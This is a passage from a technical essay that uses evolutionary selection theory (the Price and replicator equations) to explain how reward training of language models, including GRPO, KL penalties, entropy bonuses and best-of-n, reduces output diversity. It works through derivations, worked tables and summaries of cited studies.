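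*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) points out that the theorem holds exactly only under narrow assumptions. With mutation, for example, average fitness is sure to rise only if mutation is very rare, according to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). Mirror ascent on a single prompt with a fixed reward model meets these assumptions because rewards stay constant and no output turns into another. GRPO violates them because it rescales each reward using the rewards of the other samples, which makes fitness depend on the rest of the population.

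### When entropy falls and when it rises

Entropy is the average of −log p_i, so the Price equation applies to it as well. These values do change during training, each at the rate −(r_i − r̄), but the changes average to zero. Only the selection term remains:

dH/dt = −Cov(r, log p).

Entropy falls while better-rewarded outputs are already likelier than the others. It rises while better-rewarded outputs are rarer.

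Suppose outputs A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and η is such that each update multiplies their probabilities by 4, 2 and 1 before renormalising. The table shows how two policies change, one in which A starts common and one in which it starts rare.

| Updates | A starts common: shares of A, B, C | Mean reward | Effective outputs | A starts rare: shares of A, B, C | Mean reward | Effective outputs |
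|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.03 | 1.74 | 1.87 | 0.25, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.88 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.11, 0.01 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 0.47, 0.35, 0.18 | 1.29 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 0.94, 0.06, <0.01 | 1.94 | 1.27 | 0.68, 0.26, 0.06 | 1.62 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.97, 0.03, <0.01 | 1.97 | 1.15 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.02 | 1.81 | 1.69 |

Both policies start with the same entropy and the same reward variance, 0.45, so with very small steps their mean rewards would initially rise at the same rate. Their covariances are +0.37 and −0.37, and their entropies move in opposite directions at first. When A starts rare, the effective number of outputs rises almost to its maximum of 3 as A catches up with the others, then falls as A takes over.

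Liu separates the effect of the starting policy from that of training:

dH/dt = −Cov(r, log p₀) − t × Var(r),

where p₀ is the starting policy and the averages use the current one. The second term is never positive, and the factor t grows as training continues, because selection itself makes the well-rewarded outputs common. An early rise in entropy is therefore compatible with later collapse. After SFT a policy probably favours many of the answers that people like, in which case entropy should fall from the outset.

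Some rewards guarantee that entropy falls. If an output's reward is its own log-probability, the covariance between reward and log-probability is the variance of log p, which is never negative. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses a similar reward, the average log-probability per token, which developers can use when they have no verifier or human judgements. It rewards the model for being confident, and training on it lowers entropy.

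The identity is exact for the idealised update but may predict real training runs poorly, and measurements from such runs conflict. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a version for individual tokens. They report that the covariance closely matched the measured change in entropy and stayed mostly positive, which would explain why entropy kept falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy. It suggests this may be because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses a different optimiser. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that nobody can calculate the full covariance during training, because GRPO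 gives no score to tokens it did not sample.

### The extra factor in policy gradient

Most reward training adjusts the policy by gradient ascent. A language model produces raw scores called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating and renormalising them. To see the difference from mirror ascent, give every complete output its own logit. Mirror ascent adds ηr_i to the logit of output i. Gradient ascent on the mean reward, known as softmax policy gradient, adds

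ηp_i(r_i − r̄).

Subtracting r̄ from every reward would not affect mirror ascent, so the real difference is the factor p_i. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the probabilities then follow a distorted replicator equation:

dp_i/dt = p_i × [p_i(r_i − r̄) − Σ p_j²(r_j − r̄)].

The factor arises because an output affects its own logit mainly when it is sampled, so common outputs have their logits updated more often. Dividing each update by the output's probability would compensate for this. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this correction cancels out in softmax policy gradient. The algorithm of Hennes and colleagues keeps the correction and so recovers the replicator equation, but its updates are noisier. Natural policy gradient, a method that accounts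 for how far the probabilities themselves move, also removes the factor.

The distortion is large for rare outputs. In the example where A starts at 10%, A's share grows at a relative rate of 1.5 under the replicator equation and B's at 0.5. Under softmax policy gradient both grow at 0.27, so the ratio of A to B doesn't change at first, even though A has twice the reward. If A started at 5% and C at 65%, A's share would even fall relative to B's for a while. Mean reward would still rise under softmax policy gradient, but more slowly. In the original example it rises at a rate of 0.135, compared with 0.45 under the replicator equation.

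If training follows the exact gradient for long enough, the best output comes to dominate. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a closely related model. But real training stops after a limited number of updates, when a good answer that started out rare may still be rare.

Rad and colleagues find the same distortion in GRPO. They write the replicator equation as dp/dt = ηJ(p)A. Here A lists the average normalised score of each output, and J(p) is an operation that subtracts the policy's average from each score and multiplies the result by the output's probability. Their equation for GRPO applies this operation twice:

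dp/dt = ηJ(p)²A.

In the simplest case, with a perfect verifier and one correct and one incorrect mode, the probability P of a correct answer grows at a rate proportional to [P(1 − P)]^(3/2). The policy improves about 127 times more slowly on a prompt it solves 1% of the time than on one it solves half the time. With the same normalised scores but without the extra factor of P(1 − P), it would improve only five times more slowly. Many GRPO implementations also clip updates that change an output's probability too much, but Rad and colleagues calculate that for small steps this hardly affects the result.

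Not every model of GRPO includes the factor. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO as leaving the ratio between two correct answers roughly unchanged, as the replicator equation would, whereas in the equations of Rad and colleagues the ratio shifts toward the more common answer.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrated one practical effect in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both players choose the same side of a coin. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The learner also had a third action that always lost. Softmax policy gradient adapted so slowly after the switch that its shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall of Hedge, a method that uses the same multiplicative rule as mirror ascent, stayed constant. Once softmax policy gradient has made an option very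 unlikely, it is slow to make that option likely again, even when the option becomes the best one.

### Where the correspondence breaks down

The correspondence is exact for a single prompt if the probabilities of its outputs can be adjusted freely and each update uses the true reward of every output. Other algorithms can approach it. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the replicator equation for an idealised form of PPO, in the limit of small steps and with exact estimates of how good each action is. A real language model violates these conditions in several ways.

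The most important is that outputs share parameters. A model has no separate dial for each answer, so an update that makes one answer likelier also changes others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the equation for a group of sampled outputs:

d(log p_i)/dt = η Σ A_j⟨g_i, g_j⟩.

A_j is the score of sampled output j relative to its group, and g_j is the direction in which the parameters move to make that output more likely. The product ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ is large and positive when outputs i and j need similar parameter changes. Rewarding j then also makes i more likely, whatever reward i would receive. Similarly, penalising enough wrong answers can make correct ones less likely when both need similar parameter changes.

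Different prompts also share parameters, so training on some prompts can change the model's outputs on others. Barzdukas and colleagues used SFT to teach a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. After SFT, the model chose each name about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, with a reward for correct answers, after which the model chose Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although both sets contained the same questions.

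In this experiment, selection acted on a character shared across prompts, so the one-prompt equation would not have predicted the loss on label B. Liu proves more generally that if every prompt had its own independent policy and training followed the exact gradient, the chance of success could not fall on any prompt. The experiment is artificial because the researchers built the two characters in advance, and ordinary models may not divide so neatly.

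The replicator equation also leaves out recombination. In a sexual population, useful variants from two parents can combine in one offspring, whereas the equation only changes the shares of whole outputs. A language model may achieve something like recombination through its shared parameters, for instance by applying a method from one kind of problem to another. Recombination alone would not guarantee variety. *Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics*, by Rabani, Schulman and Sinclair, models two competing species that reproduce sexually. With three phenotypes in each species, diversity could at times fall almost to zero, though in many cases it kept returning.

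*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies models rewarded for giving answers that agree with their other answers. When training also includes a smoothing term that spreads probability between answers, natural policy gradient gives a replicator equation in which that term adds mutation. Ordinary policy gradient gives a different equation.

Without mutation, the multiplicative update cannot raise an output's probability from zero, and in practice much the same is true of answers too rare to be sampled. In a small simulation of GRPO, Lochab and colleagues found that two of three correct answers became so rare that they received almost no further training signal and could not recover. Wu and colleagues compared six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after verifier training. The trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions the originals could, and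 became able to solve new ones only on selected tasks. Those gains may have come through shared parameters, or from correct answers that were already present but too rare to appear in the tests.

### Prediction or redescription

The Price equation makes no predictions on its own, because it defines fitness as the growth that a type actually achieved and so fits any change. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to bring natural selection, gradient descent and many other algorithms under one formula, and states that the formula is "not an empirical hypothesis". *The problem with the price equation* (2020) goes further, arguing that this generality makes the equation's terms meaningless except in certain simple models.

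The theory can make predictions only once someone specifies in advance how reward determines fitness. Rad and colleagues did so for verifiers that make mistakes. In their equations, the course of learning depends on J, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. (This J is a single number, unrelated to the operation J(p).) Accuracy should rise when J is positive, stay level when it is zero and fall when it is negative. A positive J below 1 should slow learning without changing the final result.

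They tested this by training the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verifier's verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on the type of error |
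| 0 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change is as predicted, and more reliable verdicts produced faster learning. But predicting that direction doesn't require selection theory, since a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones will reinforce wrong answers. The collapse at −0.1 was much larger than the equations predict, because they make the speed of learning roughly proportional to J and this signal was weak. Rad and colleagues suspect that the verifier also rejected long answers that the program had cut off, which would make the true J lower. The runs were too short to show whether noisy and perfect verifiers lead to the same final accuracy.

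The entropy identity allows a more distinctive test. In Olmo 3's Instruct lineage, DPO reduced variety on average but increased it on GSM8K. A negative covariance between reward and log-probability could explain the increase, although variety was measured by embedding distance, which is not the same as entropy. Researchers could test this explanation by estimating the covariance for each prompt before training, from a large sample of scored answers, and predicting whether entropy will initially rise or fall. They could then train the same starting model with ordinary and natural policy gradients and compare the results. If the theory is right, good answers that start rare should spread much sooner under the natural gradient.

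## Selection strength and the KL penalty

Under the replicator equation, an output that earns more reward than any other gains probability until it has nearly all of it. A lead of a tenth of a point produces the same result as a lead of ten points, only more slowly. With a KL penalty, each further increase in the output's probability is penalized more heavily, and the probability stops rising when the penalty on a further increase cancels the output's lead. The coefficient β determines where that happens. At the values developers commonly use, even a modest lead is enough for one output to gain almost all the probability.

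### The optimum of penalised training

Let ref_i be the probability that the reference model gives output i. Once the objective includes the KL penalty, the fitness of output i in the replicator equation is

r_i − β log(p_i / ref_i).

An output loses fitness as it becomes more common than it was in the reference model, and gains fitness as it becomes rarer. The penalty is therefore a kind of frequency-dependent selection. Shares stop changing when all outputs have the same fitness, which happens at

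p_i = ref_i × exp(r_i/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. For any policy q, the penalised objective equals

β × [log Z − KL(q, p)],

where p is the distribution above. The objective is highest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is p itself.

Mirror ascent without a penalty passes through the same distribution. If it starts from the reference model, it gets there when the step size times the number of updates, ηT, reaches 1/β. So 1/β measures how much selection the reference population has undergone by the time training settles. For two outputs A and B, Z cancels:

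p_A / p_B = (ref_A / ref_B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

### From a 60/40 preference to near-certainty

Suppose the reference model gives two answers, A and B, equal probability, and 60% of people prefer A. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives A a reward log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, higher than B's. The odds of A under the best policy are then the human odds, 1.5, raised to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the best policy gives A.

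| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

For the 60/40 split, pair diversity falls from 0.48 at β = 1 to 0.03 at β = 0.1. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that when there are two answers, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to ref × h^(1/β), where h is the share of people who prefer it. They give the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises human preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. As a result, a slight preference for one of two synonyms can almost eliminate the other from the model's outputs.

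Strong selection can be useful when raters make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this may be random error. Raising the odds to a high power works like a majority vote. This removes noise if the 40% who chose B made mistakes, but if they have different tastes, it removes those tastes from the answers.

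The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The table assumes this scale fits human choices exactly.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe what they call preference collapse, another way to lose a minority view. It comes from a lopsided reference model and can occur even at β = 1. If the reference model favours A by 99 to 1 and people prefer A by 60 to 40, the optimal policy gives A 99.3% of the time. If people prefer B by the same margin, it still gives A 98.5% of the time.

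Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are this lopsided by drawing two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from the smaller OPT-1.3B. The reference model often assigned almost all of a pair's probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. But this comparison may exaggerate the threat to minority views, because many long texts can express the same opinion, and that opinion may be common even if each text is very rare.

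Lowering β reduces this problem and worsens the one in the table. Suppose the reference model makes B a thousand times less likely than A. At β = 1, B becomes as likely as A only if 99.9% of people prefer it, but at β = 0.1, 67% is enough. No single value of β avoids both problems on every prompt.

### Best-of-n as truncation selection

Best-of-n sampling also selects for reward, but leaves the model unchanged. It resembles truncation selection, in which a breeder lets only the top-scoring animals reproduce. Breeders measure the strength of this selection by its intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen animals' average exceeds the population's. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

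This kind of selection has a built-in limit. An answer can win only if it is among the n draws, so best-of-n can make no answer more than n times as likely as before. The total change also has a limit. Let u be the fraction of answers that score below a given one. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives a KL divergence of

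log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is 1.84 nats, and ties between rewards make it smaller. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so best-of-n has the same effect on any scale of rewards.

In quantitative genetics, truncation selection raises the log odds of a type with a small advantage by about i × d/σ, where i is the selection intensity, d is the type's average lead over the alternative, and σ is the standard deviation among individuals. Suppose modes A and B are equally common, A leads by 0.405 points on average, and answers within each mode vary with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 then chooses A about 67% of the time, while the KL-penalized optimum at β = 0.1 still puts 98% of its probability on A.

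This difference fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning narrowed summaries more than best-of-16 did. But their summaries became less varied as β rose, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

Part of the explanation may be that training stopped long before reaching the optimum. Under penalised mirror ascent from equal probabilities, the log odds of A after time t are

(d/β) × (1 − e^(−βt)).

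At t = 1, they have risen 95% as far with β = 0.1 as they would have without a penalty, and 99.5% as far with β = 0.01. In a short run, therefore, β makes little difference. That could explain a weak effect of β, but not an effect in the wrong direction.

### Dividing rewards by the group's spread

GRPO also works with a reward model. It divides by the group's standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards makes no difference. If four answers in a group of eight earn 2.00 and four earn 2.01, the better answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as they would if the rewards were 0 and 10.

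Under the plain replicator equation, the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, so selection slows sharply as the remaining outputs become similar in quality. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation makes the rate equal to the standard deviation instead. When the standard deviation has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the mean reward then rises at a tenth of its original rate rather than a hundredth. Always breeding from the top tenth of a herd has the same effect, because the selection intensity stays the same however little the animals differ.

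Rad and colleagues calculate that, with a perfect verifier and large groups, the average scores of correct and incorrect answers differ by 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This gap is 2 when half the answers are correct and about 10 when 99% are. Selection against errors is therefore much stronger when few remain than it was at the start.

With a learned reward, the same division by the standard deviation can turn a trivial preference into a strong one. Suppose a policy has only two outputs, each with a fixed reward, and training uses groups of eight. However close the two rewards are, the average gap between the standardised scores is between 1.9 and 2.6, depending on how often the policy produces each output. Standardisation makes a 60/40 preference at least 4.5 times as strong, and a 51/49 preference at least 46 times as strong. In the original form of GRPO, the KL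 penalty is applied separately from the standardised scores, so it does not grow with them. For the 60/40 preference, β = 0.1 restrains selection no more than β = 0.022 would without standardisation.

In practice, answers within a mode also earn different rewards. This spread increases the standard deviation that rewards are divided by, so standardisation amplifies small differences between modes less. But once the real differences in quality are mostly gone, much of the remaining spread may be error in the reward model, which standardisation also amplifies.

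### What a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty can preserve rare outputs, much as a steady flow of immigrants from a varied source can keep a variant in a population where selection would otherwise remove it. The rarer an output becomes relative to the reference model, the more fitness it gains. If the reference model gives every output some probability, any positive β therefore keeps every output possible at the optimum. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) rely on this property in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to detect them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to prevent mode collapse.

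With an 80/20 preference and β = 0.1, the minority answer is still possible, but its probability is about one in a million, too low for it to appear. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove more generally that, for a fixed β, a large enough lead in reward brings the best policy's probability of using one strategy arbitrarily close to 1. For two answers with equal reference probabilities, a reward lead of 4.6β puts 99% of the probability on the better one, and at β = 0.1 a 61/39 preference is enough to give that lead.

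The KL penalty also does little to stop the policy from dropping a mode, because the penalty for doing so is small. If the reference model gives a mode a share s of the probability, and the policy drops that mode but keeps the relative proportions of everything else, the KL divergence is −log(1 − s). This is 0.69 for a mode that held half the probability and 0.11 for one that held a tenth. At β = 0.1, the penalty for dropping the smaller mode is equivalent to losing about 0.01 points of reward.

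Setting a limit on total divergence doesn't solve this. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first system to apply RLHF to language models used a target divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% per step to stay near it. With a target of 1.84, the divergence of best-of-16, the trained model could still drop modes that together held 84% of the reference model's probability.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective's optimum is itself collapsed, so an algorithm that optimises it perfectly will collapse too. They argue this partly from the exponential effect of reward differences, and partly from the fact that two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. If a correct solution was a hundred times rarer at the start than another with the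 same reward, it stays a hundred times rarer at the optimum for every β.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the penalty itself. The two positions use different baselines, the first being training without a penalty and the second being people's preferences. Without a penalty, the best policy chooses answer A every time, even if people prefer it to answer B by only 51 to 49. A KL penalty leaves more variety than that, but still much less than people's preferences would justify, unless β is near 1 and the reference model favours neither answer.

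The argument about equal rewards accounts only for variety that was missing before training. Dymetman shows that with a perfect verifier, as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with the incorrect answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. If the reference model strongly favoured one solution, the filtered model will too, but training should leave pair diversity among correct answers unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that verifier training reduced the effective number of correct modes, a loss that the KL-penalised optimum cannot explain.

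Dymetman's own explanation is that a model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. It can easily give one correct answer nearly all the probability, because it only has to learn a single sequence of tokens, but keeping many correct answers in their original proportions requires it to coordinate distant tokens. When β is small, any gain in correctness outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training favours concentrating on one answer.

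Dymetman demonstrates this in a small experiment using all 27 three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence counted as correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not directly match the last token to the first. The table shows the policy before training and after training at different penalties, along with the filtered model.

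| Policy | Effective number of sequences | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 22 | spread widely, 35% correct |
| β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| β = 0.1 | 1.2 | 000 (97%) |
| β = 0.01 | 1.04 | 000 (99.6%) |
| Filtered model | about 7 | all nine correct sequences |

The policy learned to produce correct outputs by repeating one token, then collapsed to a single sequence. Even a policy able to represent the filtered model collapsed when Dymetman started training with a very small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depends on the training path as well as the objective. Large language models are far more flexible than this toy policy, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction for them, without a formal guarantee.

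### Forward KL and other divergences

The usual penalty, sometimes called reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers. If the policy has stopped producing an answer, that answer hardly affects the average. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, so it becomes large when the policy neglects something the reference model often produced. With a forward-KL penalty of weight β, the replicator equation becomes

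dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄) + β(ref_i − p_i).

This is the standard equation for selection with immigration. In each unit of time, newcomers from the reference model replace a fraction β of the population. The flow of newcomers of type i is β × ref_i, which doesn't depend on how common the type still is, so even a type that has vanished can return. The shares settle at

p_i = β × ref_i / (β + r̄ − r_i).

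The next table gives the minority answer's share in the 60/40 example, again with equal reference probabilities.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 0.01 | practically zero | 1.2% |

Under forward KL, the minority share falls roughly in proportion to β once β is small, while under reverse KL it falls exponentially. For an 80/20 preference at β = 0.1, the minority answer's share is 3.5% under forward KL and one in a million under reverse KL.

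GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless warn against assuming that a forward-KL penalty will cover every mode. The immigration equation supports this warning, because with a small β the best answer still gets most of the probability, and equally rewarded answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Xiao and colleagues show that the reference model's bias persists under every f-divergence, a broad family of measures that includes forward and reverse KL.

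Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, compared several penalties by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. They tested it on Bird, the benchmark it was trained for, and Spider, which uses other databases. They also tested whether it could still solve mathematics problems. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in the last row measures how far two models each are from their average. The mathematics column averages success rates over 8 to 64 attempts on six benchmarks.

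| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, reverse KL did as well as forward KL and better than no penalty. The two differed on tasks outside the training data, where reverse KL gave no protection and forward KL preserved the model's mathematical ability. Li and colleagues also tried stronger reverse-KL penalties, but with weights above 0.02 the model learned the task less well than it did without a penalty.

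The gains may not come only from the choice of divergence. Li and colleagues applied the forward-KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties only to prompts that the original model had solved at least six times out of eight, and trained it without a penalty on the rest. They also used only correct answers as the reference samples, so the immigrants had already been filtered for correctness. When they applied the Jensen-Shannon penalty to every prompt, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. Pass@k is also only an indirect measure of variety.

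Longer training may undo such gains. Huang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with GRPO, including versions with a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. Accuracy on AIME26, a mathematics competition, eventually dropped abruptly in all of them. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of distinct reasoning strategies.

Another approach drops the sum of reward and penalty and trains the policy to match the filtered model directly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) does this with α-divergences, a family that runs from forward to reverse KL. Toward the forward end, the policy keeps more variety but loses some precision, meaning that more of its answers are wrong. In Dymetman's toy problem, the policy closest to the filtered model by forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, because the limited policy could cover all the correct sequences only by also producing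 many incorrect ones.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for being unpredictable, independently of the reference model. With weight α, it adds −α log p_i to the fitness of output i. This has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a reference model that gives every possible text the same probability. The biological counterpart is mutation that produces every type equally often. If the bonus replaces the KL penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r_i/α). At α = 1, if raters prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, the policy produces the two answers in a 60/40 ratio.

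OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so meaningless sequences vastly outnumber readable ones. Each may earn a low reward, but together they can receive more probability than all the readable sequences. Xiao and colleagues saw this when they trained OPT-1.3B with an entropy bonus of weight 1 and no KL penalty. The model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. On Llama-2-7B the difference was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48.

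Xiao and colleagues then applied the entropy bonus only to answers that the reference model considered reasonably likely, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. In biological terms, mutation could now produce only viable offspring. They measured how far each model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers departed from the reward model's preferences. This divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The models therefore matched those preferences more closely, but this doesn't directly show that their answers were more varied.

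Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weaken its influence. The KL divergence has two parts: a cross-entropy, which is high when the policy produces texts that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the policy's own entropy. Standard training gives both parts the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy a separate weight α, and the best policy becomes proportional to

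ref_i^(β/α) × exp(r_i/α).

Now α controls the selection strength. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, a 60/40 preference for answer A makes the model give that answer 88% of the time instead of 98%. The exponent β/α also flattens the reference model, so a solution that was one-ninth as likely as an equally good one becomes one-third as likely. A KL penalty alone cannot narrow this gap at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues make the probabilities of such solutions more equal by raising the reward of good but rare outputs.

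Flattening the reference model also makes bad texts more likely. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, a text that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only four times less likely if their rewards are equal. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high α, and that settings between standard training and fully proportional representation worked best.

In experiments with Mistral-7B models trained on human preferences, SPL offered a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. This held for all nine combinations of variety and quality measures. On six of the nine, SPL also beat three more selective sampling methods.

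Standard DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. But on the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts at each, SPL was 10% more accurate than DPO and 4% more accurate than DPO with a raised temperature. SPL matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84 attempts.

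## What a learned reward favours, and what is carried along with it

A reward model learns from people's choices, so its scores reflect those people's tastes, how developers handled disagreements among them, and accidents of the training data. At the usual values of β, even small score differences from these sources can determine which answers a policy gives.

### A preference for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour typical text and that this narrows models' outputs. They measure an answer's typicality by its probability under the reference model and write the reward as

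r_i = u_i + α × log ref_i,

where u_i is the answer's true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The KL-penalised optimum is proportional to ref_i × exp(r_i/β). Since exp((α/β) × log ref_i) equals ref_i^(α/β), the optimum becomes proportional to

ref_i^(1 + α/β) × exp(u_i/β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the bias raises the exponent on ref_i from 1 to 6. A 60/40 split then becomes about 92/8, since the ratio goes from 1.5 to 1.5⁶ = 11.4, and pair diversity falls from 0.48 to 0.15. An 80/20 split becomes 99.98/0.02. Raising β weakens the effect without removing it, and at β = 1 the 60/40 split still becomes 65/35. If all answers are equally useful, the bias also makes reward rise with log-probability, so, by the covariance identity, entropy falls from the first update.

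To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured each response's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two large base models. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict from typicality which response people rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When one response was a standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful were 42% to 47% higher.

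These estimates cannot be used directly in the exponent, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token weight of 0.57 becomes a whole-answer weight of 0.0057, which gives an exponent of 1.06 at β = 0.1. The bias can still be strong, because long answers often have very different probabilities. In HelpSteer, a one-standard-deviation lead in typicality raised the reward by about 0.35 points, which corresponds to a 59/41 preference. At β = 0.1, that increase multiplies the more typical answer's odds by 33. Answers drawn from a single policy may differ less in typicality than the HelpSteer pairs did.

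Equal correctness also doesn't guarantee equal quality. A clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α measures clarity. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a broader test with 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and five base models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The preferred response was also the more probable one in 56% to 62% of pairs from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Skywork Preference, and in 52% to 56% of pairs from OpenAI's summarisation data. This test did not match responses for quality, and the UltraFeedback judgements came from GPT-4, so it is weaker evidence about human taste than the HelpSteer estimate. The claim that biased preferences narrow outputs rests on the formula. A direct test would require training one model on the original preferences and another on preferences with the bias removed.

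### When raters disagree

A Bradley-Terry reward model can represent divided opinion. If raters split evenly between two answers, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the reward favours neither. In practice, reward models often score such pairs as if one answer were clearly better.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs with only slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's 12,000. They then examined samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Preferences about length contributed to about 40% of the sampled disagreements, formatting to 20% to 32%, and ambiguous requests to about 20%. Mistakes in the responses contributed to only 14% to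 24%. Much of the disagreement was therefore a matter of taste, but developers commonly treat it as noise and train on the majority vote.

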